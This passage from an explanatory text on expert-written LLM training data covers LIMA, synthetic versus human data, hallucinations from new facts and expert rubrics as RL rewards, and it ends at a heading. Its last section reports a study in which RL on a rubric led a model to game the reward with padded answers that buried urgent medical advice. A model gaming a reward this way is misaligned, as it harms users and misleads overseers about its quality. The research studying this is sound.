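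The training data contains only the response, not the second and third columns. The pharmacist's other responses therefore have to show when each habit does not apply, for example by answering a harmless question with a short, plain yes.

### LIMA and its thousand responses

The best-known estimate of how many such responses a developer needs is about a thousand. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, with no preference data and no RL. They were testing what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

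Zhou and colleagues took 400 responses from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote another 200 themselves. They hired no domain experts, though votes on Stack Exchange presumably favour people who know their subject. They kept only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10 and a length of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and dropped any written in the first person. In their own responses, they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of these responses refused all or part of a harmful request and explained why.

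Crowd workers then compared LIMA with the April 2023 versions of other models on 300 prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RL on human feedback. When Zhou and colleagues read 50 of LIMA's responses themselves, they rated half of them excellent and six of them failures.

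Experiments on smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, tested which properties of the data mattered. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score from GPT-3.5 by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions. Using up to 16 times as many examples made no difference. A developer following these results would ask its pharmacist for fewer responses on more varied questions, and use the savings to check them.

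#### What later work made of it

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx objected that LIMA's tests mostly measured chat style. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task. They then measured accuracy and, separately, which response GPT-4o preferred.

| Task | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model | GPT-4o preferred the task model |
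|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions that need several steps (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred a model that got about 85% of the problems wrong. With task data, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the team added more. All three researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if more examples help. That interest does not easily explain the accuracy figures, which don't depend on anyone's taste. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning is less superficial than the earlier findings suggested.

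Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace these with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of $\delta$ on task $T$ when it has free use of a model's parameters $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

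The program can contain training examples, a few altered parameters or a prompt. The hypothesis then claims that many tasks that are complex without the model need only a short program with it. Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The team found that a program of 151 kilobytes, the size of one small picture, could bring models to strong performance on some tasks. Pretrained models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, while post-trained models needed far less.

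Under this definition, LIMA and its critics can both be right, because a model may need little information but many examples to learn it from. The measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. A pharmacist's thousand responses might contain only a few kilobytes of useful instruction, but the developer could still have to pay for all thousand.

### One good answer doesn't show the boundary

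The pharmacist's response is one of many good ones. Another pharmacist might follow the stricter official advice and tell the patient not to take ibuprofen at all, or might add which back pain symptoms need urgent care. A model trained with SFT can't learn from a single response which changes to it would be harmless.

The gradient of the loss makes the problem clearer. Before choosing each token, the model gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The loss at that position changes with the scores as follows:

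$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is the expert's token} \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that after "Please speak to your", the model gives "pharmacist" a probability of 0.5, "doctor" 0.4 and "neighbour" 0.001, and the expert wrote "pharmacist". Training raises the score of "pharmacist" and lowers all the others in proportion to their probabilities. It therefore lowers the score of "doctor" 400 times as much as that of "neighbour", although "doctor" would also have been good advice. Across many responses, some experts will write "doctor", and the model can learn to give both words a high probability. But this requires several responses to similar prompts, which multiplies the cost.

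LIMA, whose training data included 13 example refusals, responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It could refuse an openly improper request, such as one for a celebrity's address. But when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep, it recommended a drug and discussed the dose. The model evidently didn't learn from these examples where to start refusing. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether contrasting examples would have worked better.

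One approach in Fernandes and colleagues' survey trains a model on both good and bad responses. The model has two output parts. One learns to write from the good responses only, while the other learns to classify both kinds and steers the writing away from the bad ones. Experts who write ideal responses don't produce bad ones, so a developer would have to get those from somewhere else.

### Expert text is unfamiliar to the model

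Expert text is off-policy, so in use the model can drift into text unlike anything it saw in training. If each token has a 1% chance of being something the pharmacist would never write, the chance of getting through 200 tokens without one is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The shopping agents that copied an expert's purchases and then never bought anything were an extreme case of this drift.

LIMA had a milder version of the problem. Its 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and 15 of its 42 responses failed in ten live conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training data. When they repeated the test with the same opening prompts, 1 of 46 responses failed. The test was tiny, but it suggests that experts should write responses for the situations where the model fails, including the third or fourth turn of a conversation.

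Researchers measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model by its perplexity, which is $e^{L/T}$, where $L$ is the SFT loss and $T$ the number of tokens. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) measured the perplexity of human and model-written answers to the same questions under two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama2-13B-chat. The model-written answers had much lower perplexity, even when a different model had written them. Models fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 also consistently outperformed the same models fine-tuned on human answers.

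The paper's hypothesis is that models learn better from familiar text. But the advanced models may also have written fuller explanations than people did, which would help even if familiarity didn't matter. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) found that human text modified by a model usually has a perplexity between that of purely human text and that of purely model-written text. Expert corrections of a model's draft probably fall in between too, so they may be easier to learn from than responses that experts write unaided.

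Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality. LIMA's responses kept improving while its predictions of held-out human answers got worse, as had happened with InstructGPT, so Zhou and colleagues chose the stopping point by hand. Answer A falsely claims that ibuprofen doesn't interact with ramipril, but it has low perplexity under the model that wrote it, so a developer who picked training targets by perplexity alone would keep it.

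### Facts the model doesn't know

One reason to hire experts is that they know things a model hasn't learned. But adding those facts through SFT can make the model less reliable on facts it had already learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded something.

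The researchers first checked which questions the model could already answer. They asked it each question in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples, and collected 17 answers per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was true of 36% of the facts. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on facts that were in none of the sets, so the models had to use what they had learned in pretraining.

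The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the team stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes they had done a lot. Across all the training sets, test accuracy roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If half the set is unknown, learning all of it should cost about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between the best point and the end.

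The team also trained models on one kind of fact at a time.

| How well the model knew the training facts | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | After 50 passes, on facts it had known best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in some random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
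| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

The most worrying results are in the last column, which covers questions the model had answered correctly every time before training. After training only on facts it didn't know, it got almost half of these questions wrong. The best training facts were those it half knew. Gekhman and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with a strict reading of LIMA's hypothesis, because the choice of examples changed how well the model used its knowledge, not only its style.

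Developers can stop training early, remove the unknown facts, or keep the questions and change the answers to "I don't know". A model trained on the changed answers still attempted 56–59% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and long training didn't reduce its accuracy. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that may explain the benefit. It found that when models can't answer a question, they imitate the responses given for unknown facts in their training data. An expert who always writes a confident answer may therefore be teaching the model to sound confident when it doesn't know the answer.

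Gekhman and colleagues used a single model and answers of a few words. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before this training peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

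The drop shrank to about 2 points when the team penalised the model for drifting from a copy of itself saved after one pass over the known facts, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The team also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset in which facts come up only in passing. Normal SFT lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points when the penalty was used.

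Kaplan and colleagues traced much of the forgetting to similarity between names. After learning that the fictional city of Bergadena is in Greece, a model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Using random codes instead of names caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Medicines might be especially prone to the problem, because related drugs often have similar names (ramipril, lisinopril, perindopril), but the study didn't test them. A cautious developer would check what the model already knows before training it on a pharmacist's responses about a new drug, or would put the new facts in the prompt instead of training on them.

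### Human-written and model-written responses compared

In 2023, careful human writing could still make better training data than cheap model writing. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully selected, human-written examples. They also fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples, and crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA's responses. LIMA's examples were also much better selected, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them. The models that write training data have improved greatly since then.

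Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared what human and synthetic data achieve for the same money. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preferred responses and then applied DPO. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30, compared with about one cent for a synthetic conversation and two cents for a synthetic summary.

At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as any human source on general helpfulness. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 human examples, the best human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but it never did so for summaries. Small amounts of human data could be harmful. One model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 examples and didn't recover until about 6,000. Mixing the two sources rarely beat using the better one alone.

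This study provides less evidence about experts than its title might suggest, because its human data recorded people's preferences between responses and contained no ideal responses written by professionals. A language model also judged the results, though it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as those two agreed with each other. The one-cent price excludes the cost of the SFT already done on the model that generated the synthetic data.

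Still, the price difference would be far greater for experts. If a pharmacist spends half an hour on each response at Mercor's reported average of $111 an hour, a set the size of LIMA's costs about $55,500. The same number of synthetic conversations costs about $10. To justify the extra cost, the pharmacist's responses would have to contain something that a model can't write.

Warmth may not be an advantage of expert-written responses. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports ratings of replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71 for empathy, compared with 4.14 to 4.20 for three language models, even though the models' replies tended to follow a template, as the title indicates. The study trained no models, but it suggests that training on psychologists' replies instead of model-written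 ones could lower a model's empathy ratings, whatever happened to the quality of its advice.

### What recent training recipes use

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 contain very little text that people wrote as ideal responses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of SFT datasets for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model. Of the 2.1 million examples, 7,132 came from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and 69 were hard-coded. If people wrote only those responses, the human share would be about 0.3%. Another 302,406 examples came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. SFT was the first stage, followed by preference tuning and RL.

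Other developers reuse published datasets or their own models' successes. *Motif 3* (2026) describes SFT data drawn mainly from the Nemotron datasets, supplemented with collected and synthetic data. A preliminary model searched failed attempts for decisions that were likely to go wrong, which provided training examples for those weak points. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes selecting successful reasoning attempts, including some from early RL runs. Both methods address the problem of unfamiliar text, because much of the data comes from situations that a model reached.

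*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, introducing a corpus called SYNTH that replaces even the pretraining data with synthetic text for models as small as 600 million parameters. SYNTH started from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, so it still drew on human knowledge, but as material for a model to rework rather than as responses to copy.

Companies that don't publish their training methods may use more expert writing, such as the ideal responses clinicians wrote for OpenAI's mental-health work. Having experts write from scratch probably makes most sense where no model yet gives a trustworthy answer, or where a professional must first decide what the answer should be. A small set of expert responses could then guide a model that writes the rest, as the university team's 130 dialogues did, provided an expert checks a sample of the model's output.

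### Fine-tuning on authors' books

Developers can make training data from what experts have already written for other purposes, without commissioning anything new. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the original passage from its description.

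The human passages came from 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, who worked from the brief of 20 excerpts described earlier. In a first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated 50 authors using the same brief, without extra training. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

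| Readers and question | Prompted models | Models fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

(The first column is a conversion from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Their ratios look more dramatic than these percentages. A choice of 74 to 26 gives an odds ratio of about 8, because they divide the odds for the AI passage by the odds for the human one.)

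Before fine-tuning, only the trained writers objected to the models' prose, so general annotators' preferences wouldn't have revealed the problem. Fine-tuning reversed the experts' judgment. Afterwards, a leading AI detector flagged 3% of the passages, down from 97%, and clichés no longer explained much of what readers disliked. The imitations weren't better for authors with more published text, which agrees with LIMA's finding that quantity alone adds little. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, excluding the editing needed to make a book, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length.

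The comparison was uneven because the models had trained on an author's entire work, while the human writers had seen 20 excerpts. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so the results in the second column come from 30 short texts. The study also didn't fine-tune a model on AI-written imitations, which would have shown how much the authors' own words mattered.

Readers can judge style and literary quality from the page. If a developer used the same method on a pharmacist's published leaflets, the model would probably learn to sound like her. Patients would then be even less likely to notice when it was wrong about ramipril.

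## Scoring criteria written by experts

An ideal response gives the model one good answer to copy, while a rubric lists what any good answer has to do. A pharmacist who writes a rubric can therefore affect the scores of thousands of answers that she never reads. A grader checks each answer against her list, and the developer uses the total score as the reward in RL.

### From a judgment to a reward

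The pharmacist can start from her critique of answer A, which tells the patient that ibuprofen doesn't interact with ramipril. She turns her objection into a criterion that a grader can check in any answer: "Says that ibuprofen and ramipril do not interact." She then adds criteria for what a good answer should include and gives every criterion a weight, which is positive for content she wants and negative for content she wants to prevent. The more a criterion matters, the larger its weight in either direction.

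For each criterion $i$, the grader returns $s_i = 1$ if the answer fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. With $w_i$ for the weight, the usual reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets it out, is

$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

The denominator is the most points an answer can earn, and clipping sets any negative result to 0. Answer B is the one-sentence reply that tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can affect how ramipril works.

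| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | +5 | No | Yes |
| Says that ibuprofen can affect ramipril | +3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the kidneys | +2 | No | No |
| Suggests paracetamol | +2 | No | No |
| Says that the two do not interact | −8 | Yes | No |
| Points, out of 12 | | −8 | 8 |
| Reward | | 0 | 0.67 |

Unlike a score of 5 out of 7, the verdicts also show what B lacks. Answer C, which also covers the kidneys and paracetamol, gets the full reward of 1. But answer D, which refuses to give medical advice, gets 0, the same as answer A. Without the clipping, A would get −0.67, and training would favour D, which is useless, over A, which is dangerous.

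Most of the RL experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If the policy writes A, B, C and D, their rewards are 0, 0.67, 1 and 0, which normalize to about −0.96, 0.58, 1.35 and −0.96. Training then makes B and C more likely and A and D less likely.

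If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often when the reward is pass or fail. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. A rubric gives partial credit, so the better failed attempts usually score higher than the worse ones.

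### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known collection of expert rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it pairs 5,000 conversations about health with 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Each conversation has just under ten criteria on average, covering matters such as accuracy, communication and attention to context. HealthBench is a test, not a training set, but it scores each answer the same way as the reward above, with positive and negative weights.

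Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria apply more widely, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. For these 34, HealthBench provides 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion, so a developer can compare a grader's verdicts with those of about two physicians per pair.

The measure of agreement is balanced F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Balanced F1 averages this with the F1 score for "not met", so a grader can't score well by marking every criterion as met. Random guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1.

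OpenAI's team reported a score of 0.71 for its grader, GPT-4.1. The average physician scored 0.65 against other physicians, so the physicians' verdicts predicted one another's only moderately well. A grader can outscore the physicians without knowing more medicine, because if it gives the verdict that most of them would give, it will match each of them more often than they match one another.

Other graders do worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its weakest result was on complex responses, where it reached 0.45 and the physicians reached 0.57. The whole comparison covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so it doesn't test how well a grader applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

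Model graders make mistakes even when the right answer isn't a matter of opinion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on university chemistry answers that people had marked against yes-or-no criteria. The model gave the same verdict as the human markers 78.0% of the time, or 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. The paper's software presents each criterion to the grader separately, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the next. It also lets the grader reply that it can't assess a criterion.

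In training, the kind of mistake a grader makes matters as much as the number of mistakes, because a policy can learn to exploit a grader that accepts answers it should reject. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic rewards, concludes that rubric graders fail mostly in this way. One weak grader had a false-pass rate of 10.3% and a false-fail rate of 6.8% on medical criteria, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones. These rates were measured against the judgments of a panel of stronger models, and might have been higher or lower if doctors and scientists had set the standard.

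### Writing criteria that a grader can apply

Mehta and colleagues, who released the ComplexConstraints dataset in June 2026, describe how to write criteria that account for the grader's weaknesses. They work for Surge AI, which sells expert data, so they have an interest in showing that expert rubrics are worth buying.

Before writing criteria, the experts read several model responses and restate what the user wants. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while summarising an economics article in fluent Spanish. A criterion based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, which this user doesn't need.

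Guides to rubrics usually recommend that each criterion test only one thing. Mehta and colleagues warn that criteria split too finely can reward confident wrong answers. Suppose the pharmacist split her second criterion into "Mentions ramipril" and "Mentions an interaction". Answer A would pass both with the words "Ibuprofen does not interact with ramipril."

The expert then tests each criterion on the grader:

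1. She grades a reference response by hand and checks that the grader agrees.
2. If it doesn't, she looks for an ambiguity in the wording and revises the criterion.
3. She edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the grader's verdict changes too.

To test the grader on the criterion "Says that ibuprofen can affect ramipril", the pharmacist could change "can affect" to "won't affect" in answer B. If the grader still passes the answer, it is probably matching words and ignoring their meaning. In a real case, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration. The expert fixed this by defining poetic alliteration in the criterion.

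Mehta and colleagues also put the correct answer into factual criteria, so that the grader doesn't have to rely on memory. "Describes the interaction correctly" would be a poor criterion for the ramipril question, because a grader that makes the same factual error as the model would pass answer A.

A second expert reviews every rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. The training set has 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. Business writing makes up 39% of the set and scheduling 22%, so much of the work calls for care and office experience rather than specialist knowledge such as a pharmacist's.

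#### What training on the rubrics achieved

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 of the prompts and kept the rest for testing. GPT-5-mini judged whether a response met each criterion. Every criterion counted equally, so the reward was the share of criteria that the response met.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ComplexConstraints prompts, criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
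| AdvancedIF, tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |

The small model gained 15.5 points on held-out prompts, which brought it level with a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that had not had this training and met 73.9% of the criteria. The other two tests are better evidence, because different teams wrote them and the grading followed those teams' methods. The largest gain was in following earlier instructions in a long conversation, from 23.6% to 45.7%, even though every training prompt had only one turn. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one message takes the same skill as tracking them over several.

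Rubric rewards also worked for a much larger model, GLM 4.6, which went from 25.4% to 36.8% on held-out tasks in a simulated company.

Partial credit was probably important. As of 3 June 2026, the best model on the public version of ComplexConstraints met every criterion on only 40.4% of prompts. A model that meets each of 20 independent criteria 95.5% of the time would meet all 20 on about 40% of prompts, so many nearly perfect responses would count as failures under a pass-or-fail reward.

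The team acknowledges that the results come from a single training run. More importantly, they didn't train the same model on the same prompts with a different reward, such as rubrics written by a language model. The prompts were unusually demanding, and practice on them might have produced much of the gain under any reasonable reward. We therefore can't tell whether having experts write the rubrics contributed a lot or very little.

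### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, so a developer needs to know what an expert's rubric adds. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and model-written rubrics with the same grader. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing benchmarks, each labeled with the response people preferred. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics had four to six yes-or-no criteria.

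The table shows how often a selection of the graders picked the preferred response.

| Grader | No rubric | Rubric written by the grader | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven graders did 22 to 28 points better with human rubrics than with their own, and the difference was about 27 points for most of them. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% no matter how many of its own rubrics it sampled, but reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric.

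The models' main weakness was in deciding what mattered. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria that each method produced matched nothing on the human list. (Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", which is a bit harsh, since an unmatched criterion can still be sensible.)

In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed 3% over one that asked. A model could easily make a similar mistake with the ramipril question by writing a rubric that checks the dose but not whether the patient should take ibuprofen at all.

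The 27-point gap is probably larger than a developer would see on ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning contained hidden errors. These pairs were so misleading that two graders did worse than chance without a rubric. The team also spot-checked the annotators' rubrics against model responses to make sure they could separate good responses from bad ones, but didn't do this for the graders' own rubrics. The paper uses "expert" and "human" interchangeably for its annotators, so the gap may reflect careful human work more than professional knowledge.

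#### Evidence from training

RubricBench measures how well graders choose between two finished responses. It doesn't measure whether human rubrics also train better policies, and there is less evidence on that.

Bansal and colleagues, who work for the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, according to whether the search results answered the question, and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria:

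- the rewrite keeps the user's meaning (weight 0.35)
- it keeps names, dates and other key details (0.25)
- it adds terms that narrow the search (0.25)
- it is a clean, single-line query (0.15)

A grader scored every new rewrite from 0 to 2 on each criterion, and the reward combined the weighted scores with an automatic measure of search quality. The test measured how often one of the first three search results contained the answer. The best version with the expert rubric reached 74.0%. Training on the automatic measure alone gave 71.9%, no better than searching for the user's original question, and a pass-or-fail reward gave 68.0%. The result hardly changed when the rubric's share of the reward rose from 15% to 45%.

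This is an impressive result from 100 graded examples, but it doesn't show who should write the criteria. Bansal and colleagues didn't train a version with a model-written rubric, and a language model could plausibly have written the same four criteria. The questions also tested general knowledge and came from a public dataset, so the experts' knowledge of finance can't have mattered much.

There is some evidence that rubrics written by models instead of experts can be useful rewards, though human-written ones might be better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took most of its training rubrics from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated criteria. Training on these rubrics in the usual way raised Qwen3-4B's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6.

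As a compromise, experts can supply material from which a model writes the criteria. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a policy trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, against 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one. This suggests that a pharmacist could write an ideal response and a model could turn it into a checklist. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a model compares the preferred and rejected responses in a preference pair and writes a rubric that explains the difference. The developer keeps only rubrics that lead to the recorded preference.

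### Recovering criteria from earlier feedback

Experts often can't list their criteria on request, but they apply them whenever they comment on a draft. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, try to recover a rubric from such comments, each of which refers to a particular passage. Their method repeats a loop:

1. A language model reads a set of comments and drafts a rubric.
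2. A model sees a passage and the rubric, predicts what the expert wrote about the passage, and names the criteria it used.
3. A grader compares the prediction with the real comment, scores the match from 0 to 10 and explains the difference.
4. A model revises the rubric. It adds criteria for concerns that the predictions missed, splits those that are too broad and merges duplicates.

Steps 2 to 4 run for ten rounds, and the team keeps the rubric that works best on a separate set of comments. Each criterion states when it applies, what to say and how it differs from similar criteria, and includes examples. The method might turn the pharmacist's comment on answer A into a criterion that applies whenever an answer says two medicines are safe together. If the rubric then predicted the same objection to a correct reassurance about paracetamol, the mismatch would show that the criterion was too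 broad.

Yoshida and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks. Only two used comments that people made during real reviews. For the other seven, a language model wrote comments based on existing rubrics, including some from HealthBench. The table shows how closely the predicted comments matched the originals.

| Task | No rubric | First draft | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals, real comments | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
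| Essays, real comments | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Seven constructed tasks, average | 2.16 | 4.31 | 4.60 |
| All nine tasks, average | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement came from the first draft, and nearly all of it was on the constructed tasks, where the comments were based on a rubric and the method had a definite list to recover. The gain on real research proposals was 0.42 points, less than the run-to-run variation without a rubric. Real reviewers may be less consistent, or may comment on whatever they happen to notice. Either would limit what this kind of method can find in a pharmacist's old critiques.

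The recovered rubrics were still useful in practice. On six of the constructed tasks, a model revised poor drafts for three rounds, and the team counted how many more of the original criteria the drafts then met. The average gain was 3.41 criteria without a rubric, 4.03 with the initial rubric and 4.30 with the refined one. The final rubric for research proposals had nine criteria, which an expert could read and correct in a few minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro both generated and scored the comments. Nobody has yet used these rubrics as a reward in RL.

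*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) works from preference pairs instead of comments. Yoshida and colleagues describe it as compressing a set of preferences into a constitution, a short list of written principles. The principles succeed if they are enough to reconstruct the original choices. If the pharmacist preferred C to A, the principle "Prefer answers that warn about interactions" would reproduce her choice.

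"Prefer longer answers" would too, because C is also longer than A. But when the principles are written down, she can at least see what the data appear to reward and cross out the one about length before anyone trains a model on it.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A policy can over-optimise a rubric just as it can a reward model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, measured the effect in medicine by scoring Qwen3-4B's answers on two sets of criteria that were not used in training. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user and states it clearly.

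After RL with the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text. In another case, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

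The researchers found the cause by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase produced. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward.

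The same thing could happen with the ramipril rubric. Suppose the pharmacist adds a fifth positive criterion, "Warns about dehydration", worth 2 points. One answer covers the interaction, the kidneys, dehydration and paracetamol, but tells the patient to go ahead without asking anyone. It gets 9 of 14 points, or 0.64. Answer B, which gives the essential advice and little else, gets 8 of 14, or 0.57. Each criterion is sensible, but adding them up lets three minor points outweigh the main one.

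#### Grouping the criteria

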